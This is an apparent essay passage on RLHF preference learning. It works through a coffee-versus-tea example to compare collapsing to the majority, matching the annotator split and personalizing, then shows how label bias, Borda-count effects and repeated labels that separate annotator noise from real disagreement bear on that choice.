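Someone who asks for a drink every evening might get tired of coffee. Wanting variety is a different motive from hedging, and the lottery experiments provide little evidence about it, because a student who could be paid for only one round had no reason to want variety. It is still a plausible objection to collapse, and a small calculation shows what it would justify.

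Suppose the user loses an extra d, in the same units as before, whenever the model repeats its last suggestion. Collapse then has a loss of d per visit. A matching model repeats itself 52% of the time, so its loss is 0.101 + 0.52d. A model that strictly alternates between the drinks never repeats itself, and its loss is half of 0.253, or 0.127. Collapse has the lowest loss when d is below 0.127 and alternation has the lowest when d is above it, so matching is never the best of the three.

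Alternation requires the model to have access to its last suggestion. Without that, some randomness helps once d exceeds 0.127, but the best share of tea depends on how quickly the user gets bored, and it equals the labelers' 40% only if d is about 0.63. A taste for variety is therefore a reason to vary the answers, but not to copy the split.

### Noise that leans one way

The reasoning above depends on momentary errors canceling out on average. Sun and colleagues make this assumption explicit by drawing annotators' errors from a distribution centered on zero. If every annotator tends to overrate the longer answer, or the one that appears first, the errors no longer average to zero, and the fitted gap is the true gap plus this shared bias.

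Suppose that people would on reflection value tea 0.1 standard deviations more than coffee, but the coffee answer is longer and the extra length adds 0.353 in its favor. The labels show a gap of 0.253 for coffee and a 60–40 split, as before. Collapse gives everyone the worse answer and loses 0.1 per conversation, whereas matching loses 0.06 because it gives tea 40% of the time. Collecting more labels makes things worse, since the majority of a hundred labels favors the wrong answer about 97% of the time. If length has this effect on many prompts, collapse turns a modest preference among annotators into a model that nearly always gives the longer answer.

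The best remedy is to remove the tilt from the labels. If the tilt comes from the order of the answers, a developer can do this by showing each answer first to half of the annotators. With the same tilt of 0.353, 60% of those who saw coffee first would choose it, but only 33% of those who saw tea first would. Overall, 46% would choose coffee, so the labels would correctly favor tea.

Length bias is harder to correct, because length is part of the answer and can't be swapped. Comparing answers of similar length helps, but some users want more detail, and we can't tell from the labels whether people wanted that detail or just tend to favor longer answers. Always giving the majority answer goes wrong only if the tilt in the labels favors the worse answer and is larger than the true gap between the two. Matching the split limits the damage in that case, but incurs the 0.101 loss otherwise.

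## If the split is disagreement, should a model match it, personalize, or pick one answer?

Suppose the split is all disagreement. Sixty of the hundred annotators always want the coffee answer, forty always want the tea answer, and the model's users divide the same way. A model that always recommends coffee gives 60% of users the drink they prefer. A model that matches the split recommends coffee in 60% of conversations, whoever is asking, so a coffee drinker gets her drink 60% of the time and a tea drinker gets his 40% of the time. The average over all users is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. A model that knows each user's preference and follows it reaches 100%.

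Always giving the majority answer scores 60% and matching the split scores 52%, whether the split comes from stable disagreement or pure noise. Personalization scores 52% under pure noise and 100% under stable disagreement. Stable disagreement is therefore a strong argument for personalization, but not by itself an argument for matching.

If the model recommends coffee with probability p, the share of users who get the drink they prefer is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p. This is highest at p = 1, so always recommending coffee satisfies more users than any mixture. A developer whose model gives one answer per conversation therefore needs a reason other than satisfying more users to match the split.

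### Reasons to match

One possible reason to match the split is fairness to the minority. Under collapse the tea drinkers always get the wrong drink, while matching gives them tea in 40% of conversations. But if the aim is to do as much as possible for whoever fares worst, the best mixture is 50–50, not 60–40, because it gives everyone an even chance of the right drink.

Matching the label proportions is best under a specific view of fairness, on which doubling a person's chance of getting what she wants is worth the same whether it goes from 10% to 20% or from 40% to 80%. If the model gives the majority's answer with probability p, a developer who holds this view maximizes the sum of the logarithms of people's chances, 0.6 ln p + 0.4 ln(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.6. The result is the same as picking one person at random and following her choice, so everyone has an equal say. That is a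 reasonable way to choose music for a shared room, but it is harder to defend for a drink that only one person will have, because there is no obvious reason why a stranger's taste should decide it.

A model that matches the split also reflects the preferences of the annotators, who may not resemble the users. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that at one stage of the project, roughly 20 crowdworkers accounted for about 80% of the data. A model that matched those labels would mostly reproduce those workers' tastes.

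Another reason is that someone may want to simulate a population. Xiao and colleagues imagine a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. The decision may depend on whether customers split 90–10 or 20–80, so a model that always names the more popular dish could mislead the chain. The chain would still do better with a model that states the proportions ("about 60% would choose the meat dish") than with one that names a dish at random, since a single random answer reveals very little. Matching is useful if the chain runs the model many times and treats each run as one customer.

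Even then the cause of the split matters. A real customer with a fixed taste answers the same question the same way twice, but two independent draws from a 60–40 model differ 48% of the time. To simulate people across several questions, the model would have to keep each simulated person consistent, which matching the split on each question doesn't do. Xiao and colleagues limit their own proposal to prompts that have no single correct answer and depend on personal opinion or preference. The earlier flawed-proof example shows why this limit is needed.

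### When the user sees several answers

The case for matching is strongest when the model gives more than one answer and the user takes the one she likes. Suppose a matching model draws two answers independently. Both are tea 16% of the time, which fails a coffee drinker, and both are coffee 36% of the time, which fails a tea drinker. The share of users who find their drink is therefore 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 76%. With a collapsed model, which recommends coffee both times, the share is 60%.

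With two camps and two independent draws, the best mixture to draw from matches the label proportions. If p is the probability of drawing coffee, the share of users who get their preferred drink at least once is 0.6(1 − (1 − p)²) + 0.4(1 − p²), which peaks at p = 0.6. With three draws, the best mixture is about 55% coffee, but matching the labels lowers the share of satisfied users by less than half a percentage point.

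Showing one answer of each kind reaches 100%, which is better than drawing at random when there are only two drinks. A single reply can mention both. Random draws are more attractive when there are many possible answers and nobody has a list of the groups that disagree.

Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, study a more general problem in which a model gives a user k answers and a rival model gives one. The k answers win unless the user strictly prefers the rival's answer to all of them. They prove that for every k there is an ordinary single-answer model that, sampled independently k times, wins at least k/(k + 1) of the time against any rival. That guarantee is half the time for one answer, two-thirds for two and 90% for nine. No method can guarantee more for every population.

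The proof starts with k + 1 copies of one model that each give the same user an answer. By symmetry, each copy has the same chance of giving the answer the user strictly likes best, so that chance is at most 1/(k + 1). Cai and Zheng then show that some model is an equilibrium, meaning that no copy could raise its chance by answering differently. If a rival model replaces one of the copies, it therefore beats the other k answers at most 1/(k + 1) of the time.

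The equilibrium model need not match the split in the labels. With two camps and two draws, suppose the model recommends coffee with probability p. A rival that always recommends coffee wins with probability 0.6(1 − p)², and one that always recommends tea wins with probability 0.4p². These are equal when p is about 55%. Cai and Zheng's result is therefore a good argument for keeping some variety in a model's answers, but not for copying the split exactly.

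Cai and Zheng also show how badly a model can do when its answers lack variety. Nash learning from human feedback trains a model to have the best guaranteed record in head-to-head comparisons. They construct populations in which the resulting model can guarantee winning barely more than half of its comparisons, however many answers it draws, because it puts all its probability on the majority's favorite answer and the extra answers are repeats.

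### How to train a model to match

Ordinary training with a KL penalty matches the split only by luck, because the final proportions depend on the starting model. Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty with a bonus for spreading probability across answers. If r(y) is the score of an answer y and π(y) is the probability that the model gives it, they maximize the average of

r(y) − ln π(y).

The second term is large for answers the model rarely gives. Its average is the entropy of the model's answers, which is highest when all answers are equally likely.

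For the drinks, the Bradley–Terry scores are 0.405 for coffee and 0 for tea, so the quantity to maximize is

0.405p − p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The objective's slope is 0.405 − ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero when p/(1 − p) = 1.5, or p = 0.6. The objective is 0.916 there, compared with 0.896 for a coin toss and 0.405 for always choosing coffee.

In the general proof, the objective equals a constant minus the KL divergence between the model's probabilities and target probabilities proportional to e^r(y), so it is highest when the two match. Xiao and colleagues also prove that no other bonus of this kind works, apart from added terms that leave the best model unchanged. The weight on the entropy must be exactly 1. With half that weight, the model would recommend coffee 69% of the time, and with double the weight, about 55%. The proof rests on the same idealized assumptions as their result on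 collapse.

Their first attempt with real language models went wrong. Most possible strings of words are meaningless, and an entropy bonus rewards spreading probability over them too. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, word by word, and is usually low for fluent text. When they trained OPT-1.3B, a small open model, with the plain bonus, its perplexity reached about 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard training. They then limited the entropy bonus to answers whose probability under the starting model is above a threshold, and kept the usual KL penalty for all others.

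To test this version, they generated two answers to each test prompt and used KL divergence to measure how far the language model's relative probabilities for the two were from the reward model's. Zero means a perfect match. The average was 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, down from 2.23 under standard training, and 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, down from 1.16.

These are real improvements, but neither model comes close to matching. A model that always gave the same one of two answers would have a divergence of about 1.57 if the reward model rated that answer at 21%, and 0.69 if it rated the two answers equally.

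The OPT figure comes from runs with β = 0.1. Xiao and colleagues divide the reward model's scores by β before matching them, so in those runs a predicted 60–40 preference became a 98–2 target. With β = 1, the setting their theory calls for, the best result for OPT was a fall from 1.17 to 0.89. The Llama result does come from β = 1.

In that Llama run, the answers averaged 254 tokens, compared with 108 under standard training, and their entropy was lower, at 0.79 compared with 1.05. The researchers suggest that the method concentrates on answers above the threshold. So a model can follow the reward model's proportions more closely and still give less varied answers overall.

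Nothing in the method depends on why the annotators split, since the fitted scores are the same either way.

### What annotator disagreement rates show

Xiao and colleagues support their case for matching with the disagreement rates mentioned earlier. They give 37% for pairs of annotators and 23% for annotators and researchers, but the papers they cite give the two rates the other way round.

The 37% comes from Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, in which researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time. Xiao and colleagues describe the labelers as trained, but Anthropic selected its crowdworkers mainly for writing quality and did not filter them by label quality. The 23% comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Labelers whom OpenAI hired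 only for evaluation and did not screen agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. The screened labelers who produced the training data agreed less often, 72.6% of the time.

Whichever way round the rates go, they don't establish that people have lastingly different preferences, because lasting differences and mistakes can produce the same rate of disagreement between people. If all the evaluation labelers wanted the same things and each picked the worse answer by mistake 13% of the time, they would disagree on 23% of pairs. A mistake rate of 16% would produce the 27%, and a rate of about 25% for both researchers and crowdworkers would produce the 37%. Labelers who split evenly on 46% of prompts and agreed unanimously on the rest would also disagree 23% of the time.

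Researchers and crowdworkers may also have applied different standards. Anthropic did not expect crowdworkers to check facts, and found that they often preferred responses with links that didn't work. A researcher who tried the links would disagree with the crowdworkers, but not because their tastes differed.

In another test, OpenAI divided its labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them, and predicted the choices of the fifth. The models were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for labelers whose data they had trained on. This suggests that the models had learned little that was specific to their own labelers. But the labelers could still fall into camps with different preferences. If every group contained the same mixture of coffee and tea drinkers, four groups would predict the fifth just as well.

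### When the minority cares more

The payoffs so far give every user's preference the same weight, but the tea drinkers may care more about their choice than the coffee drinkers do. Suppose coffee is worth 1 more than tea to each coffee drinker, and tea is worth 2 more than coffee to each tea drinker. Coffee's average advantage over tea is then 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so tea is the better single answer. The labels are still 60–40 for coffee, so the fitted reward still puts coffee 0.405 ahead.

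| Rule | Coffee drinkers who get coffee | Tea drinkers who get tea | All users who get their drink | Average value if tea drinkers care twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always coffee | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0.60 |
| Always tea | 0% | 100% | 40% | 0.80 |
| Matching, one answer | 60% | 40% | 52% | 0.68 |
| Even mixture, one answer | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.70 |
| Matching, two answers | 84% | 64% | 76% | 1.02 |
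| One answer of each kind, or perfect personalization | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.40 |

The last column measures each user's gain over getting the drink she likes less. Matching now beats the collapse that training would produce (0.68 against 0.60) because it sometimes gives tea to the people who care most. It does better only because the fitted reward ranks the wrong drink higher, and always recommending tea would be better still. A developer who can't tell how strongly each camp feels might reasonably use a mixture to limit the harm from choosing the wrong drink, but that argument doesn't favor 60–40 over 50–50.

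Anthropic's interface let crowdworkers indicate how strongly they preferred an answer, but the researchers dropped comparisons with the weakest preference and gave all the others equal weight. Weighting the others by strength would have raised a problem, because one person's "much better" may be another's "slightly better".

### Why collapse does not reach the average

A collapsed model does not always give the answer people like best on average, as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) show in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is. They prove that when there is hidden context, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that people choose an answer over the other answers. The theorem assumes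 that the labels cover all pairs equally often and that the model can give each answer any score.

This follows from how the scores are fitted. With a single pair, the fit reproduces the actual share, but with several answers it instead makes each answer's predicted win rates against the others add up to the same total as its actual win rates. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted total, so the scores must rank the answers by their actual totals.

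The answer with the highest Borda count is the majority's choice when there are two answers, but with three it can be neither the majority's choice nor the best on average. For example, suppose the drinks also include juice, and people value them as follows.

| Share of people | Coffee | Tea | Juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 35% | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average value | 1.10 | 0.95 | 0.275 |

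Coffee has the highest average value, and 55% of people choose it over tea and over juice. Tea wins only 45% of comparisons with coffee but 90% of those with juice. Its average win rate is 67.5%, compared with 55% for coffee, so the reward model scores tea higher. A fit to these shares puts tea about 0.36 ahead, which predicts that 59% of people choose tea over coffee, when only 45% do. A model that collapses to the highest-scoring answer then gives everyone tea. If the developer had collected no labels on juice, everyone would get coffee.

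Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that cases like this exist, where the majority agrees with the average on every pair and the reward model still gets the order wrong. They also show that an answer's Borda count is its average percentile across people's individual rankings. Someone who strongly prefers tea to everything else and someone who barely prefers it both rank it first, so their preferences count the same.

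Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores follow the average if people's deviations from the average value are independent from one answer to the next and have the same distribution for every answer, as long as that distribution is not too unusual. Thurstone's Case V noise meets these conditions, so collapse reaches the answer with the highest average value when the split is pure noise of that kind. The conditions do not hold when the split comes from two camps whose preferences differ in strength.

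Better fitting can't fix this, because their last theorem on this point shows that no method can always recover the order of the average values from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. In the drinks example, tea drinkers give the same labels whether they care twice as much as the coffee drinkers or just as much. Asking the same people again wouldn't help, because someone with a firm preference repeats her choice whether she cares a little or a lot.

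Annotators may also have a reason to misreport their preferences, a long-known weakness of the Borda count. In the example with juice, suppose half of the coffee drinkers falsely choose juice over tea. Tea's win rate against juice drops from 90% to 62.5%, and its average falls to 53.75%, just below coffee's 55%, so coffee wins. The coffee drinkers would need to know roughly how others were voting, which most annotators don't, so this is more of a worry for feedback that organized groups of users can supply.

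Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a company that trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from mostly high-income students, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from seeing the information and the other 20% gain 10, including it raises average utility by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, even though the labels go 80–20 against it. But it doesn't follow that a model should defer to whoever feels most strongly. They also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

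Their experiment on Anthropic's data shows a related danger. Half of the comparisons were labeled for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. A reward model trained on both halves preferred the harmful response on 25% of a set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness labels. The two sets of labels conflict as those of two groups of people might, but personalizing would be a bad solution here because it would give one group the harmful responses.

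### What personalization requires

For drinks, personalization beats every other option at either strength of preference, and it doesn't require anyone to compare how much different people care. It also solves the Pell Grant problem, because the assistant can mention the grant to the students who would qualify. But it requires knowledge of the user. If a developer's guess about each user is right with probability q, a share q of users get the drink they prefer, so the guesses must be right more than 60% of the time to beat always recommending coffee.

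Often the simplest way to learn a user's preference is to ask, and if preferences are stable, asking once is enough. Guessing from group membership gains much less. Suppose that 80% of one half of users prefer coffee and 40% of the other half do. Recommending coffee to the first group and tea to the second serves 70% of users correctly, 10 points more than recommending coffee to everyone. The other 30% get the wrong drink because of the group they belong to, and some of them will object to that more than to a uniform recommendation.

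Training a separate model for each person is also impractical, and Cai and Zheng call it prohibitively expensive. They mention a cheaper arrangement. One model generates several answers, and a small additional model uses the user's characteristics and past interactions to predict which one she would choose. With five independent draws from a 60–40 model and perfect predictions, 96% of users would get the drink they prefer. The variety that matching preserves is useful here, since a collapsed model would recommend coffee all five times.

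A mistake in a stored preference can also persist. If the developer files a tea drinker under coffee and the model never suggests tea to him again, his later choices among coffees will seem to confirm the mistake. The developer can guard against this by letting users see and change what is stored about them, and by having the model offer the other drink now and then. Storing preferences is also a privacy risk, and for topics such as health or religion that risk may outweigh the benefit of a better-fitting answer.

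The larger risk is personalizing answers to questions that aren't matters of taste. If 40% of people prefer an answer that contains a factual error, perhaps because it agrees with what they already believe, a personalized model would keep giving them that error. Such a preference can be as stable as a taste for tea, so before personalizing, a developer has to judge whether each camp's preferred answer is acceptable to give. If only one is, everyone should get that one, whatever the split.

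## How do repeated labels tell the two apart?

Whether a developer should give everyone the same answer or personalize depends largely on τ. One label per person gives only an upper limit on τ, but asking the same people again provides much more information. Suppose the hundred annotators who split 60–40 over coffee and tea see the same pair again a few weeks later, and 20 of them change sides. The flip rate, or share who change sides, is 20%. If the split is still 60–40, ten people switched from coffee to tea and ten from tea to coffee.

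| First label | Coffee the second time | Tea the second time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Tea | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

If each of the hundred people had a 60% chance of choosing coffee every time, about 48 would change their answer when asked again. If 60 always chose coffee and 40 never did, nobody would. Twenty changed answers is between these extremes, and a short calculation from that number gives a value for τ.

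### From flips to τ

Suppose an annotator chooses coffee with probability p each time she sees the pair. If she labels it twice, she flips (chooses coffee once and tea once) with probability 2p(1 − p). Her average label m is 2p − 1, so this probability equals (1 − m²)/2. An annotator who chooses coffee 60% of the time flips 48% of the time, and one who chooses it 90% of the time flips 18% of the time.

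Averaging over everyone gives a flip rate of half of one minus the average of m². The average of m² is μ² + τ, so

flip rate = (1 − μ² − τ)/2.

Subtracting this from the between-person disagreement rate, (1 − μ²)/2, leaves

between-person disagreement rate − flip rate = τ/2.

For the hundred annotators, 48% − 20% = 28%, so τ = 2 × 0.28 = 0.56. The largest τ possible with a 60–40 split is 0.96, so about 58% of the variance in the labels (0.56 / 0.96) comes from lasting differences between people and 42% from their own inconsistency.

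Saravanan and colleagues also state the result as a covariance, which measures how far two quantities vary together. The product of a person's two labels is +1 if she repeats her choice and −1 if she flips, so with a 20% flip rate the average product is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The average label is 0.2 in each round, so the covariance is 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.56, which again equals τ. Passing moods and slips don't contribute, because they differ from one occasion to the next. A person's two labels resemble each other more than two strangers' labels do because of whatever stays the same about her.

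The derivation assumes that each person's two labels are independent draws with the same probabilities. Someone who remembers her first answer and repeats it breaks this assumption.

| Flip rate on a 60–40 split | τ | Share of label variance that lies between people |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.96 | 100% |
| 10% | 0.76 | 79% |
| 20% | 0.56 | 58% |
| 30% | 0.36 | 38% |
| 40% | 0.16 | 17% |
| 48% | 0 | 0% |

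A flip rate means little until we compare it with the split. On a 90–10 split, two different people disagree only 18% of the time, so a flip rate of 18% would mean the split comes entirely from noise. On a 50–50 split, the same flip rate would mean that 64% of the variance lies between people.

The flip rate also limits how many annotators can be indifferent. Someone with no preference who tosses a coin each time changes their label half the time, so the no-preference share α can be at most twice the flip rate. In the example, α is at most 40%, down from the 80% that the split alone allows.

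### Two camps that sometimes slip

τ measures how much people differ, but it doesn't describe the population. For that we need a model, and psychologists have a simple one. In a true-and-error model, each person has a true preference and occasionally picks the other option by mistake. Birnbaum (2013) traces these models to a 1971 paper by Lichtenstein and Slovic, who wanted a clear null hypothesis for analyzing cases in which people's preferences reverse between two ways of evaluating lotteries.

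Suppose that everyone slips with the same probability e, which is below one half. An annotator flips if she slips on exactly one of the two occasions, so

2e(1 − e) = 0.20,

which gives e = 11.3%. If c is the share of people who truly prefer coffee, the share of coffee labels is c(1 − e) + (1 − c)e. Setting this to 60% gives c = 62.9%. On this model, the population consists of a coffee camp of 62.9% and a tea camp of 37.1%, and everyone picks the wrong drink about one time in nine. The coffee camp is larger than 60% because slips pull the labels toward an even split.

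Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, apply the same equation to one person's answers over many blocks of questions. They imagine participants who choose between two gambles, one of which is clearly better. Each faces two versions of the choice in each of 20 blocks. Jane picks the worse gamble on 33% of trials and Joe on 30%, so they look similar.

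But Jane contradicts herself in nine of the 20 blocks, which implies that she slips 34% of the time. At that rate, slips alone should make her pick the worse gamble twice in about 2.3 blocks, and she does so in two. Her data are consistent with always preferring the better gamble. Joe contradicts himself in only four blocks, which implies a slip rate of 11%. Slips alone would almost never make him pick the worse gamble twice in a block, yet he does so in four blocks. Birnbaum and Bahra estimate that he truly preferred it in 24% of the blocks. Jane and Joe pick the worse gamble almost equally often, and only the repeats show the difference between them.

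The data can also contradict the model. Under the model, flips in the two directions should be about equally common, and fewer than half of people should flip. If 14 annotators switched from coffee to tea and only two switched the other way, something other than random slips changed the answers between rounds. The developer should find out what it was before calculating τ.

### A bell curve of tastes

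Thurstone's model suggests that people may differ by degree rather than fall into two camps. Some like coffee a lot more than tea, some a little more, and some less. Each annotator has her own average gap in liking between the two drinks, and these averages follow a normal distribution across people. On each occasion, a new, normally distributed fluctuation shifts her gap up or down, and she chooses coffee if the result is above zero. This combines Thurstone's Case I and Case II.

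In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) use a similar structure for labeling in general. They model an annotator's tendency to assign the correct label as the sum of terms for the item, her habits and the circumstances of the moment, and use a normal or logistic curve to convert that sum into the probability that her label is correct.

Let the momentary fluctuation have a standard deviation of 1, and let the personal gaps have a mean of θ and a standard deviation of ω. A person's two judgments share her personal gap but not the fluctuations, so the correlation between them is

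r = ω²/(1 + ω²).

The split gives one equation. The judgments of the whole group have a standard deviation of √(1 + ω²), and 60% of them are above zero, so θ = 0.253 · √(1 + ω²), as in Thurstone's conversion. The flip rate gives the other, because r has to be high enough that 50% of people choose coffee both times. If the split were 50–50, there would be an exact formula,

flip rate = arccos(r)/π,

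and a flip rate of 20% would mean r = cos 36° = 0.81. For a 60–40 split we have to solve for r numerically, and the answer is 0.80.

When r is 0.80, ω is about 1.98, so tastes vary about twice as much between people as one person's judgment varies between occasions. The average gap θ is 0.56. Under this model, 61% of people have at least a slight standing preference for coffee. About 36% choose coffee at least nine times in ten, 18% choose tea at least nine times in ten, and the rest, just under half, are less consistent.

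The correlation between the labels themselves is lower, at 0.56/0.96 = 0.58. A label records only which side of zero a judgment fell on, so a tiny change can flip the label of someone whose gap is close to zero. Both 0.80 and 0.58 describe the same people, so anyone comparing studies of annotator consistency has to check which kind of correlation each study reports.

### What a third and fourth label add

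The two models describe quite different populations, yet both produce exactly the table of 50, 10, 10 and 30, so two labels per person can't tell them apart. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the outcomes of repeat pairs depend on the population only through μ and the average of m². Populations that share those two numbers therefore can't be distinguished this way, however many people label twice.

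Other populations could produce the same figures. Suppose 40% of people always choose coffee, 20% always choose tea, and 40% have no preference and toss a coin. This also gives 60% coffee labels and a 20% flip rate. So does a population in which 46.7% always choose coffee and the other 53.3% choose tea three times out of four. Most people in that population prefer tea, but coffee gets 60% of the labels because the tea drinkers sometimes choose it.

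A third label gives the average of m³, which measures how lopsided the distribution of preferences is, and a fourth gives the average of m⁴. This follows from the argument for two labels, because the product of k labels by the same person averages mᵏ.

| Population | Prefer coffee | Prefer tea | Choose coffee all three times | Choose each drink twice in four labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two camps with equal slips | 62.9% | 37.1% | 44.0% | 6.0% |
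| Bell curve of tastes | 61% | 39% | 44.7% | 11.0% |
| Firm preferences and 40% indifferent | 40% | 20% | 45.0% | 15.0% |
| Firm coffee camp, wavering tea camp | 46.7% | 53.3% | 47.5% | 11.3% |

The flip rate already determines the share of people who give the same answer three times, so that share is 70% in all four populations. The third label shows only how the consistent people divide between coffee and tea, and which way the inconsistent ones lean. That is enough to identify a population with a firm coffee camp and a wavering tea camp, but two equally error-prone camps and a bell curve produce shares that differ by less than a percentage point.

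A fourth label from each person separates them much better. In the two camps, everyone has a clear preference, so few people choose each drink twice. Under the bell curve, many people are close to indifferent, so nearly twice as many split their four labels evenly. By the usual standard (5% significance and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), telling them apart takes about 1,300 people with three labels each, but only about 200 with four.

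Three labels per person are not enough to distinguish the camps from the bell curve if the camps can have different slip rates. A coffee camp of 59.8% that slips 9.3% of the time and a tea camp of 40.2% that slips 14.3% of the time give every three-label outcome the same probability as the bell curve does. The two models differ at four labels, where 6.2% of people in the camps choose each drink twice, compared with 11.0% under the bell curve. Models with unequal slip rates are used in practice. Birnbaum's *Dominance and transitivity* fits two error rates per choice problem to data from 220 participants who judged each problem four times.

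Extra labels from the same person are a problem because she is more likely to recognize a pair the fourth time she sees it than the second. A developer can instead assume the shape of the distribution. One who thinks that tastes in drinks vary smoothly can use the bell curve after two labels per person, but those labels don't confirm that the curve is right. If the developer only needs τ, the shape doesn't matter.

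### How many repeat pairs

With only 100 annotators, a flip rate of 20% has a standard error of 4 percentage points. Because τ is twice the difference between two rates, an error of one point in the flip rate shifts τ by 0.02. The 95% margin on τ = 0.56 is therefore about ±0.16, which is narrow enough to rule out both pure noise and two firm camps, but not much more.

Saravanan and colleagues give a guarantee that holds for any population. If a developer has n₁ single labels and n₂ repeat pairs on one question (one prompt with its two answers), the chance that the estimate of τ is off by more than ε is at most

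2e^(−n₂ε²/8) + 2e^(−n₁ε²/32).

To estimate τ within 0.1 with 95% confidence for one question, the developer needs n₂ = 800 · ln 80, or about 3,500 repeat pairs, and n₁ = 3,200 · ln 80, or about 14,000 single labels. This gives each term half of the permitted 5% chance of error.

These numbers are very conservative. The guarantee uses Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that labels lie between −1 and 1 and so allows for the worst case. A normal approximation uses their actual variance. In the example, the product of two labels has a variance of 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, so the margin of error on its average is 1.96 × 0.8/√n₂. This falls to 0.1 at about 250 repeat pairs if the developer already knows μ well. If there are no single labels, the developer can also estimate μ from the repeat pairs, and about 270 are enough.

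A smaller sample biases the estimate of τ as well as widening its margin. Squaring the average label, x, gives too large an estimate of μ² on average because x is noisy, and this makes τ come out too small. Saravanan and colleagues show that the shortfall is exactly (1 − μ²)/n₁ on average. On a 60–40 question with ten single labels it is 0.096, and averaging over many such questions doesn't remove it. Replacing x² with (n₁x² − 1)/(n₁ − 1) corrects the bias, and is equivalent to comparing each annotator only with the others.

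In a simulation of 250 questions, each with 512 single labels and between 2 and 64 repeat pairs, the average squared error of the estimates fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of repeat pairs, as the theory predicts. But even 32 repeat pairs leave a margin of about 0.28 either way on the 60–40 example, which is too wide to tell whether disagreement or noise accounts for most of the split.

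### Pooling questions

A developer with 10,000 questions can't collect 250 repeat pairs on each, but can estimate the average τ across them with far fewer labels. Suppose one annotator labels a question twice and another labels it once. The product of the first annotator's two labels estimates μ² + τ, and the product of labels from different annotators estimates μ², so the difference estimates τ. This estimate is very noisy for a single question, but it is unbiased, so the errors average out over many questions. If the average question resembles the coffee example, about 540 questions with three labels each are enough to estimate the average τ to within 0.1.

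Annotators need to be compared on the same question. If a developer calculated the between-person disagreement rate from the overall share of labels for the first answer shown, which is usually close to 50%, the rate would also come out near 50%. Some of the difference between that rate and the flip rate would then come from differences between questions, and τ would look too large.

The average flip rate doesn't require questions to be alike, only that the repeated questions be a random sample of the whole. But it can hide how disagreement and inconsistency are distributed across questions, which is what the developer most wants to know. Suppose every question splits 60–40. If half the questions are pure noise with a 48% flip rate, and the other half divide people into two firm camps who never flip, the average flip rate is 24%. It is also 24% if every question has a 24% flip rate. In the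 first case the developer should personalize half the questions and collapse the rest, while in the second every question mixes disagreement and inconsistency.

Repeat pairs from two annotators on the same question can show whether all questions have the same flip rate or half are noise and half are camps. Both annotators flip on 5.8% of questions in the first case and 11.5% in the second. So it is worth collecting at least two repeat pairs on some questions rather than one on each.

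To draw conclusions about a particular question, the developer needs a multilevel model, which estimates a value for each question and pulls the uncertain estimates toward the average. For preference labels, an annotator's judgment could be the sum of four terms: how much people in general favor one answer, how strongly she favors some feature such as brevity, her own taste on this pair, and random variation from moment to moment. The second term carries over between questions, so if she has chosen the shorter answer 40 times out of 50, her choice on a new pair is partly predictable even if nobody has labeled that pair more than once.

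The last two terms are hard to separate without repeats. Chew and colleagues had this problem with 500 reasoning problems, each labeled by four annotators who judged the labels and their written explanations again two months later. The model that compared each annotator with her own later verdict had only one such verdict per label. They note that the leftover variation therefore mixes instability in a person's interpretation with the circumstances in which she gave the verdict.

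A multilevel model usually assumes that the questions' values come from one common distribution, typically a normal one, which is doubtful if some questions are matters of taste and others have a right answer. Modeling each kind of question as a separate group helps. The simplest versions also assume that everyone's answers are equally noisy. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that annotators in a dataset called PluriHarms varied in how inconsistent their answers were within a theme, and that they fell along a continuum, with no separate group of bad annotators. Removing a few careless people would therefore not make the equal-noise assumption accurate.

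The identity for τ still holds with such differences, because it is an average over people, who can each have any m. A two-camp model with one slip rate no longer holds, and it will overestimate the error rates of some careful annotators and underestimate those of some careless ones.

### A workable design

Saravanan and colleagues intend repeats for a small calibration subset, with ordinary single labels making up the rest. The developer should pick the questions and annotators for this subset at random, because volunteers or the fastest workers may be unusually consistent or inconsistent. Oversampling narrow splits is reasonable, since τ can be largest there, as long as the developer weights the results to correct for it.

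Annotators should not know which pairs are repeats. In the lottery experiments described earlier, people who knew a question would come up again often varied their answers on purpose. Birnbaum and Bahra hid their repeats among other questions. In their second study, at least 107 other choices separated two appearances of the same problem, and participants came back for a second session after a week. A preference dataset has plenty of ordinary pairs to hide repeats among. But a prompt and two long answers are probably easier to remember than a pair of gambles, so a delay of some weeks seems safer.

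The developer should also randomize the order of the answers each time the question is asked. Suppose that in the earlier population, where 20% of people always choose coffee and 80% have no preference, those with no preference always click on the first answer. The true τ is 0.16.

| Order on the second occasion | Flip rate | Estimated τ |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the first time | 0% | 0.96 |
| Random again | 40% | 0.16 |
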